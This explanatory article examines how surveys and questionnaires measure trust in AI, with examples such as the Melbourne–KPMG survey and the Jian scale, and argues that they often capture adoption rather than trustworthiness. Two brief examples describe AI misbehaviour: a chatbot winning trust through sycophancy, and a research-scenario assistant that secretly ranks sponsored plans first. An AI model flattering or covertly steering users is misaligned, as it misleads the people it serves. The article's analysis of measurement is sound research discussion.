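# AI trust metrics that measure adoption rather than trustworthiness

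## Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and adoption

Polling firms, psychologists, software companies and governments try to measure people's trust in artificial intelligence (AI) with public surveys, questionnaires that people fill in after trying a system, and logs of what a product's users click. Much of what they measure as trust is people's willingness to use an AI system, accept its output or approve of its spread. This willingness is separate from how well the system works, but readers can easily mistake a high trust score for evidence that the system works well.

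In a hypothetical case, an insurance company gives 200 claims handlers an AI tool that reads each claim and recommends a payment. Of them, 170 open the tool every working day, and 150 agree with the statement "I trust the tool" in the annual staff survey. An auditor then checks the recommendations against the policies and finds that one in five is wrong.

The three figures describe different things, so they do not conflict. The auditor's figure concerns **trustworthiness**, the properties that justify relying on a system, such as accuracy, safety and security. These properties do not depend on what anyone thinks of the system. **Perceived trustworthiness** is a person's judgement of how far a system has them. A handler who never hears about the corrections may sincerely put the error rate at one in a hundred. **Trust** is a person's willingness to rely on a system when something is at stake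 and the outcome is uncertain.

**Reliance** is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or handing it a task. If the handlers pay what the tool recommends 95 times in 100, at least 15 of those 95 payments are wrong. **Adoption** is whether, and how often, people use a system at all. It counts all 170 daily users equally, whether they overrule the tool all day or never check its recommendations. **Acceptance** is approval of a system's use, or the stated intention to use it, and it may be high among people who have never opened the tool.

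The survey answer is the hardest of the three to classify. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, point out that someone who says they trust an AI tool might mean that it performs well, that they could depend on it in an uncertain case, that it is somehow sincere or good, or only that they use it.

### Two definitions of trust

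Research on trust in AI draws on two definitions that predate modern chatbots. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) identifies them as the most cited in the field.

The first comes from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) wanted to explain why one person in an organisation trusts another. They defined trust as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", where being vulnerable means having something important to lose. This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. In their model, a person's level of trust depends on their general readiness to trust people and their judgement of the other's ability, benevolence and integrity. The person then compares that level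 with the risk in the situation, and acts only if the trust is greater. A supervisor who trusts an employee takes a risk only when acting on that trust, for example by handing the employee an important account.

In *Trust in automation* (2004), the engineers Lee and See worried about pilots who leave a failing autopilot in charge and mill operators who reject a useful automatic controller. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. They draw on the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, for whom beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. In this chain, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Workload, lack of time or an operator's confidence in their own skill can break the link between them, so Lee and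 See warned against calling the behaviour itself trust.

Trust is an intention in the 1995 definition and an attitude in the 2004 one. Wisniewski and colleagues connect the two with the example of a car's navigation system. A driver may have a favourable attitude towards the system's ability to find the best route in rush hour, but after weighing that against the risks she perceives, she forms no intention to follow it and stays on her usual road. Everett and colleagues combine the two ideas as "attitudinal trust", an attitude that reflects a willingness to rely on something under uncertainty.

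Mayer and colleagues also gave advice on measurement, which shows how surveys about trust could come to ask about willingness to use. They wanted researchers to measure risk-taking as actual behaviour. Because trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, they wanted it measured with a survey or a similar method. When the trusted party is an AI system rather than a colleague, being vulnerable mostly means depending on its output, so the survey item becomes "How willing are you to rely on this system?" That is close to asking "How willing are you to use it?"

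Replacing vulnerability with reliance is consistent with the 1995 definition of trust, but replacing reliance with use can leave out what a person stands to lose. Someone who would happily use a chatbot to write a limerick loses nothing if the limerick is bad, so by that definition their willingness to use it is not trust. A survey item about use can stand in for trust only if respondents know what they would be risking. Mayer and colleagues also insisted that the question "Do you trust them?" needs completing with "to do what?" A pollster who asks about "AI" in general leaves respondents to decide that for themselves, and one may think of a spelling checker while another thinks of a medical scanner.

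### Trust and mere reliance

The 1995 definition covers only trust in another party whom the trusting person perceives as acting with volition, a restriction that matters a good deal for machines. Mayer and colleagues wrote that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather.

Some philosophers argue that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, which would make "trust in AI" a misleading name for reliance. The dominant paradigm of trust in philosophy is trust between persons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On the standard account, as Everett and colleagues describe it, genuine trust requires the other party to be capable of good will or of responding to a commitment. A program is capable of neither, so people can only rely on it, as they rely on a chair. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group on guidelines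 for trustworthy AI, called the idea behind those guidelines "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. *Keep Trusting*, by Zanotti and Schiaffonati, quotes him and concedes that a certain discomfort seems justified. Mark Ryan also rejects the assumption that AI can be a proper object of trust, according to the summary of his paper in *In AI We Trust* (Pedeferri, 2021).

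Everett and colleagues allow that the philosophers may be right about what AI is, but they consider it a separate question whether people treat AI as a social agent that one can trust. They argue that people do. People extend social rules to machines, see personalities in them, and find it natural to say "I trust the AI" but odd to say "I trust the moon". This argument fits the 1995 definition fairly well, because that definition requires the trusting person to perceive volition in the other party, even if it has none.

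The reply establishes that trust in AI is a real state of mind that psychologists can study, but not that such trust is appropriate. Everett and colleagues also take seriously the worry that talk of trustworthy AI shifts responsibility from developers to their products. The dispute largely leaves aside trustworthiness in the sense of accuracy, safety and security, since an auditor can check those properties even if AI is only a tool.

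### Use without trust, and trust without use

Mayer and colleagues separated trust from cooperation, and their reasons apply almost unchanged to software. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm, or because he has no alternative. A claims handler may open the tool because her manager counts logins, because the company has switched off the old system, or because she finds it convenient. If she checks every figure before paying a claim, she removes most of her vulnerability to the tool's errors and hardly needs to trust it. She may also like having something to blame. Everett and colleagues suggest that people may rely too heavily on AI where it spares them effort or responsibility. Any of these handlers could be among the 170.

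People also leave reliable systems unused. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but who don't have time to engage it or find that doing so takes more effort than it is worth. Everett and colleagues add anxiety about new technology and a sense that the stakes are too high. People can also object on moral grounds, believing that an autonomous weapon hits its targets but still wanting no army to have it. And someone who never drives may think highly of navigation systems but have no use for one.

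The best argument for inferring trust from behavior comes from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who was writing about public institutions, not AI. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), one of her BBC Reith Lectures, she observed that people told pollsters they mistrusted the police and hospital consultants, but still called the police when trouble threatened and complained when their operations were late. People who seriously mistrust tap water, by contrast, boil it or buy bottled water. Expressing mistrust takes no effort, so she took people's actions as the better guide where they have options.

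But she added that use is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust where opting out is hard or impossible. By that test, daily use of a free app with a dozen rivals is some evidence of trust, at least if its users have something to lose. Logins to a tool that an employer requires are almost no evidence. Most real cases probably fall in between, because alternatives usually exist but cost money or take effort. Everett and colleagues more bluntly advise policymakers not to treat use of AI as evidence of public trust or acceptance.

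### Construct validity

**Construct validity** is psychologists' term for the extent to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. It is at issue when a count of logins is called a measure of trust. A measure can be precise and consistent but still lack construct validity. For example, a tape measure round the head gives the same precise number every time, but that number is useless as a test of intelligence.

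Researchers have several ways of checking validity, and Everett and colleagues list those that the makers of trust questionnaires have used:

- Content validity: experts judge whether the items cover the concept.
- Convergent validity: scores agree with those from other measures of the same thing.
- Divergent validity: scores stay apart from measures of different things.
- Criterion validity, in one common form: scores move when an experimenter makes the system better or worse.
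- Predictive validity: scores forecast what people go on to do.

Divergent validity is probably the most important check for measures of adoption. A "trust score" that varies only with usage is a measure of usage. Convergence between measures can be misleading, because two questionnaires about willingness to use a system will tend to agree even if neither measures trust. Everett and colleagues warn of the "jingle-jangle fallacy", in which researchers use one term for different things or different terms for similar things, and trust research is prone to both.

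The problem is worse when a metric is easy to measure. O'Neill complained in 2002 that officials chose performance indicators for schools and hospitals because they were easy to measure and control, and that even the people who devised them knew they were surrogates at best. Adoption is very easy to measure, since most online products log it automatically.

Even a measure of trust with perfect construct validity would measure people's attitudes rather than the tool's trustworthiness. The 150 handlers who say they trust the tool may be reporting their attitude with perfect accuracy, even though one in five of its recommendations is wrong.

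### Well-placed trust and calibration

In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill argued that the sensible aim is to trust the trustworthy and refuse trust to the rest. Many people assume that more trust is better, but she called that a stupid aim, citing the investors who trusted too much when they placed their savings with the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Trusting well requires judging whether a particular party is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. Some of her friends are competent and honest, but she would not ask them to post a letter, because they forget. An institution cannot build trust directly, since trust is for other people to give, but it can be trustworthy and give people usable evidence that it is.

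In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a Gresham College lecture, she added that trust is valuable to those who place it only if they place it well, while misplaced trust can be quite valuable to people in the business of duping others. Even an honest software company earns the same subscription fee whether a customer's trust is sound or mistaken, so its own trust figures give it little reason to find out which customers have misplaced their trust.

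Lee and See define **calibration** as the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's actual reliability. They graph trust against the system's capability, and the two match along the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which may lead people to misuse the system. Points below it represent distrust, which may lead people to neglect a system that would have helped. A change in the person's impressions alone can move a point off the diagonal. For example, a chatbot might gain trust through **sycophancy**, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of merit, without becoming more accurate.

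Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If the insurance tool's error rate fell from one in five to one in fifty and the handlers' trust barely changed, their resolution would be poor. Specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions or moments rather than to the system as a whole. For example, if the tool gets 5 of every 70 car claims wrong and 15 of every 30 flood claims, its overall error rate across those 100 claims is still one in five. But a handler who trusts it equally on both kinds of claim will trust it too little on cars or too much on floods, and researchers cannot detect this with a single survey question about "the tool".

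The graph is also hard to use in practice because it requires trust and capability to share a scale, and in surveys they seldom do. No one can say which point between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree" is the right answer for a tool that errs one time in five. Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring each of a person's decisions against whether the system was right. **Appropriate reliance** is following the system when it is right and not following it when it is wrong, and **overreliance** is following it when it is wrong. Good calibration does not guarantee appropriate reliance. A handler who knows that the tool is right 80 times in 100, and follows it every time, has an accurate view of it but still makes 20 wrong payments.

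Whether she should use the tool at all also depends on what would happen without it, which Wisniewski and colleagues include in their account of appropriate trust. If handlers working alone get one claim in three wrong, a tool that gets one in five wrong is an improvement, and the company has reason to welcome its 170 daily users. If handlers get only one in twenty wrong on their own, those 170 people are making the company's decisions worse by using the tool.

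## The Melbourne and KPMG survey of 47 countries

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, applies the willingness definition of trust to the general public. Between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, 48,340 people in 47 countries filled in its online questionnaire. The researchers surveyed a little over 1,000 people in each country, matched to the national population by age, gender and region. KPMG and the university paid for the study, and the university's researchers ran and analysed it independently.

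The survey is the fourth in a series that began in Australia in 2020, and it appears to be the latest. KPMG published another AI survey in October 2026, but its respondents were 2,131 senior leaders rather than members of the public (Sugue, 2026, *KPMG survey finds AI shift to governance & security*).

### How the survey measured trust

Gillespie and colleagues partly solved the problem of respondents picturing different things when they hear "AI". They randomly assigned each person to one of four subjects: generative AI, which produces text, images and other content; AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients; AI that helps managers decide whom to hire and promote; or AI systems in general. Each person then read a short description that covered what the system is for and how it works, but not how often it makes mistakes.

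The report's core question is "How willing are you to trust AI [specific application]?" According to the appendix, the trust score combines seven items, answered on a scale from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing". Some are about relying on AI, such as willingness to "rely on information or content provided by an AI system". Others are about sharing information about oneself so that a system can perform a task. At least one is directly about willingness to trust AI systems.

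The information-sharing items come closest to measuring vulnerability, since a person who hands over private data has something to lose. The reliance item doesn't specify the stakes, so "information or content" could mean a recipe or a drug dose. For healthcare AI, 57% were willing to share information but only 48% were willing to rely on the output. The researchers attribute the gap to patients' habit of giving doctors their details, which has little to do with AI.

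The survey measured perceived trustworthiness, acceptance and use separately from trust. For perceived trustworthiness, nine items asked whether people believe that most AI applications, for example, "produce output that is accurate" or "are safe and secure to use". Another question asked how far people accept or approve of the use of AI. Another asked how often they intentionally use AI tools, excluding AI that runs unseen in email filters and search engines.

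| Measure | Answers that count towards the figure | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Regular use | Every few months or more often | 66% |
| Perceived trustworthiness, overall | "Somewhat agree" or stronger | 58% |
| Perceived ability | "Somewhat agree" or stronger | 65% |
| Perceived safe and ethical use | "Somewhat agree" or stronger | 52% |
| Willingness to trust | "Somewhat willing" or stronger | 46% |
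| Acceptance | "Moderately" or stronger | 72% |

Comparisons between these figures depend on where the survey set each cut-off. It counted people as trusting AI only if they answered above the neutral midpoint, which excluded the 19% who were neither willing nor unwilling to trust it. People counted as accepting AI if they chose the middle of five answers or higher, and 33% chose one of the top two. "Regular" use includes people who use an AI tool every few months, while 38% use one weekly or daily.

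In the survey, 46% of people trust AI, two-thirds use it, and 38% use it every week. Trust is lower than overall use but higher than weekly use. The headline of Knowles (2025), *Global study reveals public trust is lagging growing AI adoption*, fits only the first comparison.

The 58% and the 46% are easier to compare because both count answers at least one step past neutral. Gillespie and colleagues explain the gap by noting that trusting a system involves risk, while judging it trustworthy does not.

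Healthcare AI was the most trusted of the four subjects, with 52% willing to trust it, compared with 42% to 45% for the others. But only 18% of the people assigned to it reported any experience with it, compared with 50% for generative AI. The researchers suggest that people trust it because they value more precise diagnosis and already trust medical professionals, which would mean that part of its score reflects the reputation of doctors.

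### What the correlations show

People's trust scores correlate at .70 with their acceptance of AI and at .48 with how often they use it. A correlation of 0 means two measures have no linear relationship, and 1 means they have a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, which is about half for trust and acceptance and a little under a quarter for trust and use.

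The lower correlation with use, .48, counts in the survey's favour, because a trust scale that merely measured use would probably have a much higher one. The scale correlates more strongly with acceptance, and most strongly with perceived trustworthiness, at .79. Beliefs about AI may lead to willingness, and willingness to approval, much as in Lee and See's chain from belief to behaviour. But a general liking for AI could also influence all three sets of answers, since each person gave them in one sitting.

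The correlations also don't show the direction of influence. Trust may lead people to use AI, or good experiences of using it may lead them to trust it. A third factor, such as income, may also raise both. People with high incomes are twice as likely as those with low incomes to trust AI, and much more likely to use it. Gillespie and colleagues state in their appendix that nobody should infer causes from these data. They are less careful in the main text, where they describe trust as underpinning acceptance and sustained adoption and present the correlations as confirmation.

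Another of their findings weakens the case that distrust holds back adoption, at least at work. They asked the 27% of employees who never intentionally use AI in their jobs why they don't, and allowed several answers. Of these employees, 58% said AI tools are not helpful, required or used for their work, and only 12% said they do not trust the tools. Distrust was more common in several rich countries, including the United States and Australia, where 15% to 20% gave it as a reason.

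The researchers also built a statistical model of what predicts trust and acceptance. Its strongest predictor of trust combines the belief that current laws make AI use safe with confidence in the institutions that develop and use it. When this predictor rises by one standard deviation, the model predicts that trust rises by .62 standard deviations. The figures for the other predictors are .23 for expected benefits, .11 for knowledge of AI and −.08 for concern about risks. In this model, unlike elsewhere in the report, "trust" combines people's willingness with their perception of trustworthiness.

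All of these predictors describe people, mostly their beliefs. If the relationships were causal, a government could raise the trust score by persuading the public that its laws were adequate, without making any system safer. People who cannot test a system themselves can sensibly judge it by the safeguards around it. But most respondents were unaware of any laws or policies that apply to AI, which means many of them had little basis for judging whether the laws are adequate.

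### Different scores for the same products

The share of people willing to trust AI ranges from 79% in Nigeria to 25% in Finland. Yet many people in these countries use the same products. Among employees who use AI at work, 73% use general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. The share of these employees who use free public tools is nearly the same in emerging economies (71%) as in advanced economies (70%). If trust scores measured trustworthiness, people using the same product would give it roughly the same score wherever they lived.

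One objection is that the products differ between countries. A hospital in Lagos may run different diagnostic software from one in Helsinki, and a chatbot may write better English than Finnish. China is a clear exception to the argument because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there. Such differences could justify some of the variation in trust.

But trust also differs widely between countries that share a language. On the seven-point scale, it averages 5.3 in Nigeria, where English is the official language, and 3.6 in Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Brazil scores 4.4 and Portugal 3.7. Egypt scores 4.9 and the United Kingdom 3.9, although chatbots generally handle English at least as well as Arabic. Local deployments cannot explain much either, at least in healthcare and hiring, because only 18% and 21% of the people assigned to those subjects reported any experience of AI use there.

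Differences between the samples may explain part of the gap. Online panels in emerging economies contain too many graduates, who tend to trust AI more. Graduates make up 78% of the Nigerian sample but 35% of the Finnish one. The differences between countries remained after Gillespie and colleagues allowed for age and education. They don't report a similar check for income, even though income and AI training had the strongest effects of the personal characteristics they examined. People in some countries may also choose the extremes of a rating scale more readily than people in others.

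A better defence of the scores is that the same tool can be worth relying on in one place and not in another. The researchers suggest that AI may fill gaps in emerging economies where people have little access to information or professional services. Someone with no doctor nearby may be right to consult a chatbot that a Finn with a good clinic would be right to ignore. Both may trust the chatbot the right amount, in which case their answers reflect their circumstances as well as the tool.

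This defence works less well for perceived trustworthiness. In Egypt 72% agree that AI systems are safe and secure to use, while in Finland only a third do. A shortage of doctors may make a risk worth taking, but it does not make a chatbot more secure. So unless the systems differ greatly between the two countries, many people in at least one of them are probably mistaken. The survey cannot show which, because it has no independent measure of safety.

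### Falling trust and rising use

Gillespie and colleagues asked people in 17 countries some of the same questions in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and again in late 2024. The share willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%. The share who saw AI as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%, and the share who were worried about it rose from 49% to 62%. Meanwhile, the share of employees who used AI at work, even rarely, rose from 54% to 67%.

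Language models improved greatly over those two years, so a trust score that tracked the quality of AI systems should have risen. But the comparison covers only AI in general, healthcare AI and hiring AI, because the researchers didn't ask about generative AI until 2024. Hiring software may have improved less than chatbots. And by 2024 many people probably thought of a chatbot when they heard "AI systems in general", which few would have done two years earlier.

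The fall is also smaller than it appears from the percentages. Average willingness to rely on AI dropped from 4.3 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale. A small shift in the average can move many people across the cut-off between neutral and "somewhat willing". The two surveys used different samples, so they show a trend in the population but not how individuals changed their minds.

The researchers think that people learned about AI's limitations as they used it more, including "hallucinations", the false statements that chatbots present as fact. They call the decline in employees' trust a healthy recalibration. This is plausible, and if they are right, trust scores fell as people's judgement improved. But alarming news coverage could also have made people warier, and trust could have fallen too far. Researchers would need to know how reliable the systems were to tell recalibration from excessive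 distrust.

The trend helps separate trust from adoption. At any one time, people who trust AI more tend to use it more, but over time the population as a whole came to use AI more and trust it less. In the United States, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 37% to 66%, while their average trust in it at work barely moved, from 4.1 to 4.2. An organisation would have learned little from trust scores about how quickly AI was spreading, and if it had inferred trust from usage, it would have got the direction of change wrong in most of these countries.

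### Unchecked output and mistakes at work

The survey's questions about behaviour at work come closest to measuring the quality of people's reliance on AI. Among employees who use AI at work, 66% had relied on its output without evaluating the information, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI. These percentages are probably based on about 23,600 of the 48,340 respondents, because 73% of the 32,352 working respondents use AI at work at least a few times a year.

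Both figures include people who answered "rarely". The 66% who had relied on unevaluated output is made up of 24% who did so rarely and 42% who did so sometimes or more often. The 56% who had made mistakes is made up of 25% who made them rarely and 31% who made them sometimes or more often. The figures therefore show how many people have ever done these things, not how often they do them. An employee who made one AI-related error in a thousand tasks would be included in the 56%, as would someone who made one every day.

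People who rely on unchecked output aren't necessarily overrelying on it, since the output may be right, and checking every line of a routine summary could take longer than writing it. The figure for mistakes is better evidence of overreliance, because many of the people who reported them presumably followed a system when it was wrong, although the researchers note that some may have misread correct output. Both figures could be too low, because people may be reluctant to admit carelessness even in an anonymous survey, and they cannot report errors they never noticed.

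About half of employees (53%) are willing to trust AI at work, and a similar share of those who use it have made mistakes because of it. The trust score does not measure these mistakes, and the report does not show whether the people who trust AI most make more or fewer of them.

### How trust and adoption became merged

Gillespie and colleagues interpret their results more carefully than many people who cite them. They caution against treating lower trust in rich countries as a deficit, since it may be a rational response to the current state of AI use and regulation. They also write that high levels of trust and use "are not simply end goals", and recommend helping employees develop trust that fits what a system can do.

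Other parts of Gillespie and colleagues' work blur the distinction. The report offers four "pathways to trusted and sustained AI adoption", based on its statistical model, and their published summary also uses the phrase "trusted adoption". The phrase could mean adoption of systems that deserve trust, and some of their advice supports that reading. They recommend monitoring systems for reliability and having independent bodies check them, which could reveal or prevent real faults. But the phrase could equally describe adoption of a faulty product that its users trust, and the two cases would look the same in the model.

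Publicity and press coverage blurred the distinctions further. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) opens by claiming that more than half of people are unwilling to trust AI. The actual share is 35%, and the release reaches a majority only by adding the 19% who were neither willing nor unwilling. KPMG's *Empowering trust in AI* says 54% of people are wary of AI's "trustworthiness", but that figure comes from the question about willingness to trust. On the separate question about trustworthiness, 58% answered favourably. UNLEASH (2025), a publication for human resources managers, did the reverse, reporting the fall in perceived trustworthiness from 63% to 56% as a fall in trust.

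KPMG also has a commercial interest in the subject. In the business school's release, its global head of AI, David Rowlands, says that the potential of AI "can only be fully realised if people trust the systems". He then promotes the firm's Trusted AI service as a way to make trust "measurable for clients". On its page about the previous edition, KPMG presents public confidence in responsible AI as something companies need "to drive adoption".

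## Trust questionnaires in human-computer interaction research

Academic studies of trust in AI usually ask about a particular system that participants have just used, watched or read about. The researchers can measure or set how well that system performs, then check whether trust scores rise and fall with its performance. Many never check this and instead test a questionnaire by whether its scores predict people's intention to use the system. A questionnaire can pass that test without anyone learning whether the system works.

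*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies and finds that the questionnaires differ a good deal, but researchers build most of them in roughly the same steps.

### How researchers build a trust scale

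Choung, David and Ross (2022), in *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*, asked 640 American adults to rate statements, or "items", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They based the items on the idea that trust rests on another party's ability, benevolence and integrity. For example, "Smart technologies work well" covers ability, and "Smart technologies care about our well-being" covers benevolence.

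Choung and colleagues then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together. If people who call a technology reliable also tend to call it dependable, a single underlying opinion, or "factor", may explain both answers. An item's loading on a factor shows how closely the two are related. "Smart technologies are reliable" had a loading of .92 on one factor and close to zero on the other. The items came from three concepts (benevolence, integrity and ability), but the ratings formed only two groups. The researchers named the group of benevolence and integrity items human-like trust, and the group of ability items functionality trust.

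Next comes internal consistency, the extent to which items in a group agree with each other. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items whose pairs correlate at *r* on average, its standardised form is:

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, recommend an alpha above .7 for an experimental scale and above .8 for an established one, but below .95 for both, because a higher value suggests that the items repeat each other. Choung and colleagues' two scales scored .92 and .91. Alpha rises with the number of items. If the average correlation between items is .4, three items give an alpha of .67 and twelve give .89. Alpha also does not show what the items measure, so twelve questions about how pleasant a chatbot's voice sounds could have an excellent alpha.

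The last step is validation, in which researchers compare the scores with something else that should be related to trust. Most of their evidence of construct validity comes from this step, and their choice of comparison limits what they can conclude. Choung and colleagues compared trust with people's other opinions about the technology and their intention to use it.

### Trust in acceptance models

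Some trust questionnaires draw on the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989 to explain why people take up new technology. In the model, a person's intention to use a technology depends on how useful and how easy to use they believe it would be. Researchers measure both beliefs with questionnaires.

*Trust and TAM in Online Shopping* (Gefen, Karahanna and Straub, 2003) added trust to the technology acceptance model (TAM). An online shopper deals with a company as well as a website, and the company might cheat. Gefen and colleagues found that trust was as important as usefulness and ease of use among experienced online shoppers. They also found evidence that trust grew from believing that the seller had nothing to gain by cheating and that the site had safety mechanisms, and from a typical-looking interface, which a dishonest shop can copy.

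Choung and colleagues applied the extended model to AI in two surveys, one of 312 American students about voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and one of the 640 adults about smart technologies in general. The table shows a sample item for each measure and the measure's correlation with intention to use.

| Measure | Sample item | Correlation with intention to use |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (students) | "I trust that my privacy is protected when using AI virtual assistants" | .40 |
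| Human-like trust (adults) | "Smart technologies are truthful in their dealings" | .57 |
| Functionality trust (adults) | "Smart technologies are reliable" | .65 |
| Ease of use (adults) | "I would find AI smart technologies to be easy to use" | .66 |
| Usefulness (adults) | "I find AI smart technologies useful for me to accomplish tasks" | .76 |
| Attitude (adults) | "Using AI smart technologies is a good idea" | .85 |
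| Intention to use (adults) | "I intend to continue using AI smart technologies" | – |

Some of the trust items overlap in meaning with usefulness or intention to use, though none is explicitly about whether people will use the technology. "Smart technologies work well" is close to "smart technologies are useful", and "using them is a good idea" is close to "I intend to use them". In most cases, the closer an item's wording is to using the technology, the more strongly it correlates with intention to use it.

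The word "trust" also meant rather different things in the two surveys. Of the four trust items for students, two were about privacy and data protection, one about whether authorities control the companies effectively, and one about whether the assistant serves the user's interests. None was directly about whether the assistant's answers are correct. The students' average trust was 3.03 out of 5, almost exactly neutral, while their intention to use the assistants averaged 3.77. Nearly all (96%) had already used one.

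Choung and colleagues then used path analysis, which fits a chain of influences that researchers specify in advance, to estimate how strongly each belief contributes to intention. When trust is one standard deviation higher, intention is .32 standard deviations higher among the students, and .36 or .42 higher among the adults, depending on the kind of trust. The corresponding figures for ease of use are .63 and .71. Ease of use also predicts trust itself, so simpler menus might raise a product's trust score without making the product more accurate. But Choung and colleagues acknowledge that their data are correlational and cannot establish causes.

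Even a very strong correlation between trust and intended use also cannot show that the use is warranted, because the calculation does not include the system's accuracy. Suppose a manufacturer replaced the software in its voice assistant with a version that made twice as many mistakes. If users did not notice, their ratings would stay the same, and so would every correlation in the table. If they did notice, trust and intention would probably fall together, and the correlation could be as high as before. The questions in the survey of adults were about smart technologies as a class, so there was no particular system whose accuracy anyone could have checked.

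None of this is a fault when the acceptance model is used to explain adoption. A hospital that has bought an accurate diagnostic tool has good reason to ask why its doctors don't use it, and it helps to learn that they find it confusing. But researchers go wrong when they present the results as findings about trustworthiness. Choung and colleagues conclude from their student survey that designing a trustworthy technology is vital, and they offer their scale for "the future study of trustworthy AI", but their evidence concerns what makes people willing to use a product.

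### The Jian scale

The most widely used trust questionnaire in this research is a 12-item scale that grew out of a report for the US Air Force. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) laid the groundwork in that report, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, and three of them published the scale in 2000. Five items are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and seven are positive, such as "The system is reliable" and "I can trust the system". People rate each item from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"), and researchers commonly reverse the negative ratings and average all twelve.

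The scale mixes several concepts. "The system is reliable" measures perceived trustworthiness and "I can trust the system" measures trust, but "I am familiar with the system" measures neither. Someone who uses a system every day could give it a 7 for familiarity while thinking poorly of it. Moving that answer from 1 to 7 adds half a point to a 12-item average, so adoption can raise the trust score directly.

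According to an expert review in George Mason University's scale database, the scale's developers tested single words with participants but built the final scale from statements, and did not report how they turned the words into statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues later found, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, that the original version skews towards positive ratings.

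Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension because the two had an almost perfect negative correlation in their data (about −.95). Scharowski and colleagues tested this assumption on 1,485 Americans and found a weaker correlation of −.70. They then used confirmatory factor analysis, which measures how well a structure chosen in advance reproduces the pattern in people's answers. Separate factors for trust and distrust clearly fit better than a single factor. On one index of fit, where values of .95 or more are good, two factors scored .952 and one scored .887. On another, where values should be below .06, two factors scored .103 and one scored .157, so neither structure fit well by that index.

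A person can trust a system for one task and distrust it for another. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of someone who happily lets a chatbot write poems but always double-checks its scientific references. That person could score high on both trust and distrust. Combining the two into a single score would put them in the middle of the scale, along with people who have no opinion of the chatbot.

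The second factor could also come from how the items are worded. All the distrust items are negative and all the trust items are positive, and some people misread negative items or answer them carelessly, which alone can split the answers into two groups. Scharowski and colleagues concede this but think the distinction has enough theoretical support to keep, and they advise researchers to report separate scores for trust and distrust.

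McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, found the same two groups of items but still used a single average. They argue that the scale's high internal consistency (alpha) suggests that the items measure a similar concept. This argument is weak because, as Razin and Feigh explain, alpha assumes that a scale has only one factor and so cannot show that it does.

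### Tests with good and bad systems

Both teams also showed people systems that worked well or badly and checked whether the trust scores differed, which the acceptance studies did not do. Their results are the best evidence that a questionnaire can track reliability.

Scharowski and colleagues showed each participant two short videos, one of a chatbot and one of a driverless car. In each pair, one system worked and the other failed. The working chatbot answered basic questions correctly, saying for example that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the failing one claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. The working car travelled safely through a city, while the failing one approached a crosswalk without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian.

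McGrath and colleagues had participants read stories about AI systems instead of using real ones. In the story the researchers relied on most, the reader is looking for a phone plan with help from an AI assistant they have used before. In the good version, the assistant's top recommendation last time turned out well. In a version with poor performance, the recommended plan had bad reception and too little data, and the reader was stuck with it for six months. In a version with poor integrity, the assistant had put sponsored plans first without saying so, and the reader paid more than necessary. Other stories involved a self-driving car, a medical diagnosis app and a flight-booking app.

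McGrath and colleagues also wanted a scale short enough to use repeatedly during a task, so they cut the twelve items to three, on which people rate how confident they feel in the assistant, how reliable they find it and how much they can trust it. They tested the short form on new participants, about 90 for each kind of fault.

The table shows average scores on the 7-point scale. Cohen's *d* is the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. The values for the videos follow from the averages and standard deviations that Scharowski and colleagues report for their seven trust items.

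| What participants saw | Questionnaire | Bad version | Good version | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a chatbot | Seven trust items | 2.00 | 4.57 | 2.0 |
| Video of a driverless car | Seven trust items | 2.06 | 4.10 | 1.6 |
| Story about a medical app | All 12 items | 2.66 | 4.66 | 1.9 |
| Story about a phone plan, poor performance | Three-item form | 2.66 | 5.22 | 2.1 |
| Story about a phone plan, poor integrity | Three-item form | 2.92 | 5.30 | 1.9 |

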